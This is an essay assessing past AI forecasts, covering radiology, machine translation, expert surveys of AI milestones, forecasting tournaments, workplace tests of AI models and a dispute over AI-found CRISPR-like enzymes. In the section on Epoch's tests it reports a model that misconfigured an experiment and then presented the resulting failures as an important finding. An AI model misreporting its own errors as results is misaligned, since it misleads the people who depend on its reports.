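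Most of the approved software also answers just one question about one kind of image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of American scans. Rare conditions are harder to cover because developers need many labelled examples. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and in how they record data, and a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told Mousa that their software labels surgical staples as bleeding. In 2024, 38 per cent of the models whose makers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital.

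**Liability.** American regulators allow most AI radiology software only as an aid to a doctor who signs the report. They demand much stronger evidence for software that works alone, including proof that it will reject blurred images and other scans it can't read reliably. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed (one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion"), because a single fault in a program could harm thousands of patients.

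Not everyone thinks these rules are wise. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI at once. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes his remark and disputes it. The rules are starting to loosen in Europe. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that a September 2026 certification lets one company's software report normal breast screens without a radiologist in 32 countries. In Britain, a trial with 700,000 women is testing whether software can replace the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). If such programmes succeed, Hinton's forecast will look more accurate for screening than for the rest of radiology.

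Forecasters in 2016 could most easily have found the weakness in their predictions by looking at radiologists' experience with earlier detection software. By 2010, radiologists were using it to read about 74 per cent of American mammograms. It had done well in trials, but in ordinary clinics that adopted it, doctors carried out 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. A 2004 experiment suggests one reason. Specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68 per cent. Many of those using the software seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

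Deep learning is much better than that software, and MASAI shows it can help in a real screening programme. But other tools still add work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check which of its findings are false.

### How Hinton revised his view

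Hinton told Lohr in a 2025 email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to read most medical images within a few years.

The first part fairly describes what he knew about, but it doesn't justify the advice, because someone who thinks software will take over only one part of a job has no reason to tell people to stop training for that job.

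He was more candid in the June 2026 interview. His picture of the profession, he said, came from a former student who did not much like people and had become a radiologist who only read scans. He had also failed to see that demand for health care is elastic, so that cheaper reading leads to more scans. He still thought AI would end up reading nearly all of them, and he would not say whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer. (He put the number of approved AI systems at around a hundred. Mousa counts more than 700 for radiology alone, so he still seems to be following the field from some distance.)

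Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's estimate that he was off by a factor of about three. That would extend his five-year forecast from 2016 to about fifteen years, so the prediction could be checked again around 2031.

His point about elastic demand is sound but incomplete. More scans mean more work for radiologists only if each scan takes some of a radiologist's time. If AI reads nearly all of them alone, as Hinton expects, software will do most of the extra work. Something close to this has already happened in translation.

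### Google's new translator

When Rick Rashid gave a speech in Tianjin in 2012, a neural network recognised his words, but older software translated them into Mandarin. Google Translate used this older kind of software until 2016. The software split each sentence into words and short phrases, looked up likely translations in a huge table, and pieced them together.

In September 2016 Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues at Google described a replacement for the company's phrase-based translation system. One recurrent network with eight layers processed the whole sentence, and another generated the translation piece by piece. At each step, an attention mechanism determined which parts of the original to use. The system split rare words into fragments so that it could attempt to translate words that were not in its training data. Google used it first for Chinese to English, and in November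 extended it to translation between English and eight languages.

People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Translation | Old system | New system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
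| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The last column is (new − old) / (human − old), calculated from unrounded scores. Google announced these results as a 55 to 85 per cent cut in translation errors, but the raters had not counted errors. Their ratings rose by about half a point out of six, while a reader who took Google's figure literally would have expected far fewer mistakes. The gain was still very large for one change of method. Google also admitted in its announcement that the system dropped words, mistranslated names and translated each sentence without using the rest of the page.

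Gideon Lewis-Kraus told the story in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, published in the New York Times Magazine in December 2016. The article opens with Jun Rekimoto, a Tokyo professor who noticed one night that Google Translate had suddenly improved. Rekimoto translated the beginning of Hemingway's *The Snows of Kilimanjaro* into Japanese himself and had Google translate it back into English. The old system had produced near-gibberish about what the leopard was doing on the mountain. The new version was almost natural, apart from a missing article before "leopard".

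Lewis-Kraus wrote that the system had improved overnight by about as much as the old one had in its whole lifetime. He read the result well, and he was right to treat it as a sign of what neural networks would do with language. Nine months after Google's paper, another group at the company introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. But Lewis-Kraus made the same mistake as Hinton about what a radiologist's job involves. He named medical diagnosis as a field under immediate threat and described the radiologist's skill as something close to pattern-matching.

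### Hofstadter's towels

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who also translates literature, published the best-known objection, *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, in The Atlantic in January 2018. He based it on sentences he had tried himself.

One passage described a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so both cars are *sa voiture*. Google produced the equivalent of "his car and his car". A person who understood the point would add *à lui* ("belonging to him") and *à elle* ("belonging to her").

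Another passage, in German, about universities after the First World War, said that women scientists were out of the question. The German word for the scientists has the feminine ending *-innen*, but Google translated this only as "scientists did not question anyway", which lost the sentence's main point, that women were excluded.

Hofstadter was right about the 2018 system, and his examples exposed errors that an average rating hides. Google's raters had judged sentences one at a time. Later in 2018, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk retested a Microsoft system that the company claimed had matched human translators on Chinese news. Professional translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents instead of single sentences.

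Hofstadter's forecast has held up less well. He wrote that machines would translate jokes, novels and poems well only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, and that this was "extremely far away". Within about five years, chatbots that had learned mainly by predicting text could correctly translate his sentences about the two cars. Those sentences have been famous since 2018, so, like Karpathy's photograph of Obama, they are no longer a fair test. But the leading models usually also translate new sentences of the same kind correctly, such as one about his dentist and hers. Literary translation at the level Hofstadter wanted is harder to judge. In 2023 he told an interviewer that recent AI had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

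### What happened to translators

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 68,000 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2016 and expected 18 per cent growth by 2026. In 2024 there were about 75,000, a rise of roughly 10 per cent in eight years, and the bureau expected only about 2 per cent more over the following decade. Median pay rose from about $46,000 to about $59,000, which barely kept up with inflation. These figures include interpreters, who work with speech, so people who translate documents may have fared worse than the combined figures indicate.

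In a 2025 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford compared American regions where people used Google Translate heavily with regions where they used it less. They estimated that without machine translation, the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The estimate depends on the regions being otherwise comparable, but it fits what translators report. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 per cent of the translators who answered had already lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

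Demand for translation was elastic. Lewis-Kraus reported that Google's users were already asking for 140 billion words a day in 2016, far more than human translators could have supplied. Machines did nearly all of this extra translation, because nobody has to take responsibility for the translation of something like a restaurant menu. For contracts and medical leaflets, a client may still want a person who does.

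Gans argues that radiologists are an early warning for other occupations, and that people should be more confident about other jobs because radiologists are doing well. The experience of translators suggests that this is too optimistic. Radiologists had licences, insurers and varied work to protect them, and many occupations have none of these.

### Ng's one-second rule

In November 2016 Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, offered a rule of thumb in Harvard Business Review. If a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, "we can probably automate it using AI either now or in the near future". He added that the method needed a lot of data pairing each input with the right answer.

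Ng's rule worked for many of his examples. One was finding abusive posts online, and Mousa reports that machines now make 94 per cent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram. Face recognition and speech transcription became routine too. Ng also noted that such tasks are usually part of a larger process, a caution that would have improved Hinton's forecast.

But how long a task takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. Most people see at once that Obama's foot is on the scale, but no system could explain that joke until about 2023. In November 2026 the best models still miscounted objects in pictures that people find easy. Ng's "near future" is vague, but seven to ten years is a generous reading.

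The rule also set no upper limit on what AI could automate. Ng's list included translating an English sentence into French, which takes most people much longer than a second. The rule was useful for choosing a project in 2016 but a bad guide to choosing a career. Managers who concluded that slow, careful thought was safe from automation would have been badly wrong by 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

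In 2017 Ng's Stanford group trained a network called CheXNet on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. When he announced the result, Ng asked whether radiologists should be worried about their jobs.

### Capability or adoption

For radiology, enthusiasts are about half right to say that they judged the technology correctly and that hospitals were slow to adopt it. In 2021 no software could do what Hinton had predicted, so rules and insurers don't explain why his forecast had failed by then. By 2026 they explain more of the delay, especially in breast screening. Hinton also misjudged the job itself, since even perfect reading would have left most of a hospital radiologist's tasks undone.

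Adoption was hardly an obstacle in translation, because Google could switch hundreds of millions of users to the new system without asking them, and a bad translation usually did them little harm. The enthusiasts' error was about capability, and it was fairly small. They mistook near-human ratings on single sentences for near-human translation.

Even an accurate system that people have agreed to use may not help them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

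## Forecasts collected by survey, 2012–2016

Surveys give a fairer picture of what a field expected than famous quotes do, because they also record the answers that nobody would have quoted. People still quote Hinton's advice about radiologists, for example, partly because it was so wrong. Two surveys cover these years. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked machine learning researchers a similar question and also asked about 32 specific tasks.

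Enough time has passed to grade the forecasts for most of the tasks. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did fairly well overall, but they expected progress in language, programming and mathematics too late and progress in robotics too early. Their dates for human-level machines are much harder to use, because small changes in the wording of the questions moved them by decades.

### Four groups and a new term

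Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to avoid terms that would put some experts off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked by what year each person saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it, provided that science continued without major disruption. These are the median answers:

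| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 |

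The overall median of 2040 mostly reflects who replied. People at the general intelligence conferences, who attended because they thought general intelligence was worth pursuing directly, gave 72 of the 170 answers. The other three groups gave dates close to 2050.

Some sceptics refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not responded, and three of them answered. Two of the three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group did, but three people are too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to respond.

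It is too early to grade the main forecast. The median date for a 10 per cent chance was 2022, and the absence of such a machine that year is consistent with a 10 per cent forecast. The answers about which research approaches might contribute most are more revealing now. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent. Neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 and large datasets 36. Those last three produced most of the progress that followed, yet none of them got a majority, even though the most cited authors answered seven months after AlexNet's win.

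Some respondents read the situation better than the totals suggest. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Bart Selman wrote that the combination of large datasets, growing computing power, better sensors and AI techniques seemed to be speeding up the field. He called the recent successes "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

### What 352 researchers were asked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey opened on 3 May 2016, seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to answer.

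Those who replied had fewer citations than those who didn't (about 2,700 on average, compared with 4,500) and had spent less time in the field. These differences probably didn't skew the forecasts much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

Each person considered four of the 32 tasks, so between 24 and 52 people answered for each task. They estimated when the task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of this, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. Newspapers reported these combined dates.

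### Decades from a change of wording

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports inconsistent answers from the two halves of its sample on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents asked for a year gave a median of 40 years until a 50 per cent chance, while those asked for a probability gave a median of only 30 per cent within 40 years.

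The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" mattered even more. Some respondents predicted when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others predicted the same for every *occupation*. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined date was 45 years away for tasks and 122 for occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines would be able to do this within 20 years was 10 per cent for tasks and 0.01 per cent for occupations.

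One possible reason is that people in the second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking through a surgeon's day may make full automation seem further off. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023 and found the same gap, with forecasts of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. They wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they did not know what caused it.

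The definition may also explain why the 2016 dates were later than Müller and Bostrom's. The most similar question gave a median of 2057, against 2040 in the earlier survey, despite three more years of success for deep learning. But Grace's team had deliberately used a stricter definition, every task rather than most professions, and had asked different people. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task much sooner than those who had taken it in North America, in 30 years rather than 74.

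The method of averaging survey answers can change the forecast date. Grace and colleagues' method puts the 50 per cent point for mastering all Atari games in 2025. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) combined the same answers, giving less weight to extreme ones, and got late 2033.

These differences suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one when asked. A 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that a few dozen of them were completely certain of human-level AI by a particular year, and advised readers to "be less certain about this kind of thing". This was a sound reading that didn't require hindsight.

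### Twenty-four milestones

By December 2026, the combined date had passed for 21 of the 32 tasks. At least three of the other tasks had already been done, ahead of their combined dates. In the table, "on time" means within one calendar year of the forecast. Outcomes up to early 2023 mostly follow *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article by the blogger Scott Alexander. Later outcomes are judgments based on public evidence.

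| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | On time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Late |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2022 | 2022, disputed | On time |
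| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | No clear case known | Late |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | 2022 | On time |
| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects | 2020 or 2026, by wording | 2021 | On time |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2022, disputed | Early |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 | About 2024 | On time |
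| Handle telephone banking as well as staff | 2024 | Not by 2025 | Late |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021, disputed | Early |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No clear case known | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, disputed | Early |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | About 2025 | On time |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2025 | No test as worded | Ungraded |
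| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023, disputed | Early |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | Early |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | No test as worded | Ungraded |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 | Early |
| Explain its moves in computer games | 2026 | 2022, disputed | Early |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2028 | 2021 | Early |
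| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | Early |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, disputed | Early |

In total, ten milestones arrived early, six on time and six late, and two are ungraded. Five of the early ones are things a chatbot does with text or code. Three of the late ones are games, and two require a robot to handle objects.

Telephone banking differs from the other tasks because it depends on language. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation by 2024, but the task also involves unusual requests and access to a bank's systems. In August 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing an AI voice system, and admitted it had misjudged how many staff it needed.

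The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, in 2050. Even the respondents who answered in years, and who generally gave earlier dates, put only a 10 per cent chance on this happening by 2031. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best student. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a similar result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where a Google model reached gold-medal standard within the normal time limit.

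### Whether a task was done as worded

Several of these verdicts depend on the exact wording of the milestone. The StarCraft milestone required a program to win at least half its games against the best players. DeepMind's AlphaStar was stronger than 99.8 per cent of players in 2019 but did not beat the very best. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, first counted it as a success but changed his mind after readers objected.

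Levermore and Alexander also disagreed about the history essay. In February 2023 Levermore found no convincing case of a chatbot's essay earning high marks, and a teacher gave two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less. Alexander counted the task as done in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then, and it wrote much better essays, so Alexander's date seems fair.

The Python question describes a program "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Language models were trained on a great deal of public code, including the sorting methods in question. They passed in 2021 if "given" covers only what the user types, but they fail if it also covers the training data. The theorem question requires a machine to both think up theorems and prove them. OpenAI's proofs in the autumn of 2026 settled conjectures that people had posed, so they meet the harder requirement,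 proving the theorems, but do not clearly meet the requirement to think them up.

The word "feasible" is the hardest part of the question to grade. Respondents expected Angry Birds to be achieved soonest, but mainly university teams entered the yearly competition, and no large laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt, so respondents might have been right that such a laboratory could win within a year. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked instead when each task would be "achieved and made public", which a grader can check.

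Graders can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met by DeepMind's Agent57 in 2020, while Alexander lists it as unmet. Alexander's first table gives dates for transcribing speech and re-creating a scene from a new angle, but his second table lists both as unmet.

### Grading the group

Zhang and colleagues made the earliest check of the 2016 answers. They calculated from those answers that about four milestones should have arrived by January 2022, and that anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. They counted two that had arrived by then.

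Levermore's check a year later covered all 32 tasks. He judged that ten had happened, while the forecasts implied about nine. He first gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, which he later corrected to 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast date had been 1.5 times as far away, and to 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. So the group was not clearly too hopeful or too cautious overall.

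But 0.21 is a modest score. Somebody who gave every task a probability of 10/32, or 31 per cent, would have scored (10/32) × (22/32), which is also about 0.21. That person would have needed to know the total in advance. Still, the comparison suggests that the researchers were better at guessing how many tasks would fall than which ones. (Levermore's method was a little hard on them, because he rounded most of their probabilities down.)

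Alexander was far more impressed. He found that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". But in 2023 a forecast of 2026 could already have proved too late, though not yet too early. He also wrote that only Angry Birds had fallen outside the range the experts were 90 per cent sure of. By then, the year by which the median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance of success had passed for only three tasks, so this was one miss out of three.

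By the summer of 2026, nine tasks had passed their forecast year. AI had achieved four of them: poker, sorting, grouping pictures and answering simple factual questions. For the other five, there seems to be no public demonstration that matches the survey's wording. Well-calibrated forecasters would have expected about eight of the nine to be achieved by then. Some of the five may have been feasible but never attempted, but the researchers were probably too confident about the tasks they considered easy.

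Alexander lost faith in the forecasts when he looked at a repeat of the survey from the summer of 2022. Respondents expected machines to take between four and ten years to do five things that, according to his judges, ChatGPT did three months later. They also expected machines to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had beaten professionals in 2019. He suspected that people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten, whatever the current date. If so, some of the good forecasts of 2016 were lucky, because chatbots happened to arrive about that many years later.

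### One essay, two scores

Alexander's best example was the history essay, which he said the experts had predicted for exactly the right year. The answers behind that date show how little a median can prove. These are the medians from the two halves of the group:

| How people had to answer | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the year | 10% by 2018 | 50% by 2023 | 90% by 2031 |
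| Name the probability | 25% by 2026 | 50% by 2036 | 90% by 2066 |

The 50 per cent point is 2023 in the first row, as Alexander reported, and 2036 in the second. Grace and colleagues' combined date was 2026.

Both rows can be scored on the same event, that a machine writes such an essay by 2026. The second row gives this a probability of 25 per cent. The first row has no figure for 2026, but a straight line between 50 per cent in 2023 and 90 per cent in 2031 gives 65. If the essay counts as done, the squared gaps are

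(0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56

Researchers drawn at random from the same population therefore look like good or poor forecasters depending on which form of the question they received.

An exact hit is also weaker evidence than it looks. A median date means only that the event is as likely to come before it as after. A forecaster who gives median dates for twenty tasks is well calibrated if about ten arrive by those dates, even if none arrives in the year named. Of the 19 graded tasks whose dates have passed, 13 arrived early or roughly on time. With perfect medians, the expected number would be 9 or 10, and chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in twelve. Even that overstates the evidence against the forecasts, because the tasks were not independent: one invention, the chatbot, completed several of them within a few months.

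### Thirty years of the New York Times

The nearest thing to a survey of the press is a count of articles, such as the one Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published in 2017. They searched New York Times articles from 1986 to mid-2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid people online to judge how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was and which hopes and fears it raised.

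The newspaper's coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009, three years before Google's cat network, so deep learning cannot have started the rise. Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage in every period, by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years. Fears of losing control of AI took up more than three times as large a share of the coverage in the last few years as in the 1980s. Concern about ethics and jobs also increased, as did hopes for health care and education.

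Later studies of the American press had broadly similar findings. Ching-Hua Chuan, Wan-Hsiu Sunny Tsai and Su Yeon Cho examined AI coverage in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main subjects, and articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal used software to measure the tone of news about AI, and in 2020 they reported no sign of the negative bias that many researchers had complained of.

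This evidence makes it unlikely that stories about killer robots were typical of the coverage, however well people remember them. It is much less useful for judging whether the coverage was accurate. Markoff's article on the cat network would count as optimistic whether or not its figures were right, and a story about software replacing radiologists could count as both a hope for medicine and a fear for jobs. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of these articles and graded their predictions.

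## How results of 2025 and 2026 have been read

One superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 5 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol and another gave it 8 per cent, but two people are too few to show whether good generalist forecasters usually underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger test. By mid-2025 the results showed that specialists had underestimated language models and superforecasters had underestimated them more.

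Commentators in 2025 and 2026 also repeated some older mistakes. They mistook test scores for the ability to do a job, and they reported careful estimates without their caveats. But in two of the three disputes described below, a company held most of the evidence, a problem for outsiders that was rarer in 2012.

### Forecasts that have come due

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and rewards for accuracy, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI:

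| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average squared gap | 0.58 | 0.82 |

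In the last row, each outcome counts as an event that either happened or did not. Both groups scored much worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not independent.

Across all resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists' better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about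 their own fields as much as knowledge.

Neither individual forecasters nor the median of all forecasts beat a rule that simply continued the existing trend, although the median was far more accurate than a typical individual. This was partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions was also not correlated with forecasters' views on the risk of human extinction, so a good record on benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's opinion about the end of the century.

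One of the questions due in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and specialists at 9 per cent. Naming a judge is a neat way to make a vague term gradable, but it means forecasters have to predict what Bostrom will say.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current monthly surveys of a standing group. Repeated surveys leave a dated record of how people change their minds, which hardly any commentator of 2012 left. In August and September 2025, the institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

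Summaries of AI forecasting surveys have repeated familiar mistakes. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error that the institute later corrected. One question had asked panellists to predict how the LEAP panel would judge AI progress in the future, but the institute presented their answers as their own probabilities for that progress. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a blog post about another survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" on AI's forecasting ability and left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but dropping qualifications was also the most common fault in retellings of Google's cat experiment.

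### Test scores and a day's work

For about a year and a half, the usual measure of AI programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model had to write a fix that passed the project's tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but announced in February 2026 that the scores had lost their value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A reader could not tell from a score alone which error was larger.

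Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

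This does not mean that the models had done 65 per cent of the work, because they may have met the easier requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who knew the subject would have to notice the mistake, discard the conclusion and run the experiment again.

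In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in about four weeks.

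The finding that no model passed any task depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing that models fail. The finding is accurate for the remaining tasks, but it does not mean that AI had taken over none of Epoch's work.

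People who tried the same models themselves were more impressed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He excluded most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them, and said the model still fell well behind people in important areas. He and Epoch therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president said that AGI was here, according to Latent Space, but that claim is too vague to grade without a definition.

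Sceptics can misread a fast-moving field too. A reader commenting under Epoch's October article cited what they called a starker result, from a test in which the best AI agent automated 2.5 per cent of 240 freelance projects. The reader put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 1.7 per cent. By November 2026 those figures described the previous year's systems.

A high benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work, and the leading models still needed supervision on Epoch's tasks. It is not settled how well 11 tasks at one small research organisation represent work in other offices, or which model is best at work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering. They chose fields where they expected advanced AI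 to be most valuable, while Epoch chose tasks that its staff happen to do.

### Who found the enzymes

Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it does not train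 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

Mestre's objection makes the result more credible but less original. If two groups found the same enzymes, the enzymes are probably not an artefact of one group's software. The groups may have found them independently, because anybody with good methods can search a public database. The disagreement is mostly about why the search succeeded, especially how much the agents contributed.

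Google's cat network raised a similar question in 2012, because people had chosen to look for the cat unit. An outsider dividing the credit for the enzymes would need the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, the order in which the agents narrowed their search, and the dates of the Copenhagen team's work. A complete log could establish how much people steered the search but not, by itself, whether anything from the Copenhagen conversations had reached the model.

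The enzymes' function was still unknown in early October, so nobody could judge what the discovery would change in practice. A headline about a new CRISPR would have been premature even if Claude had found the system without help.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research
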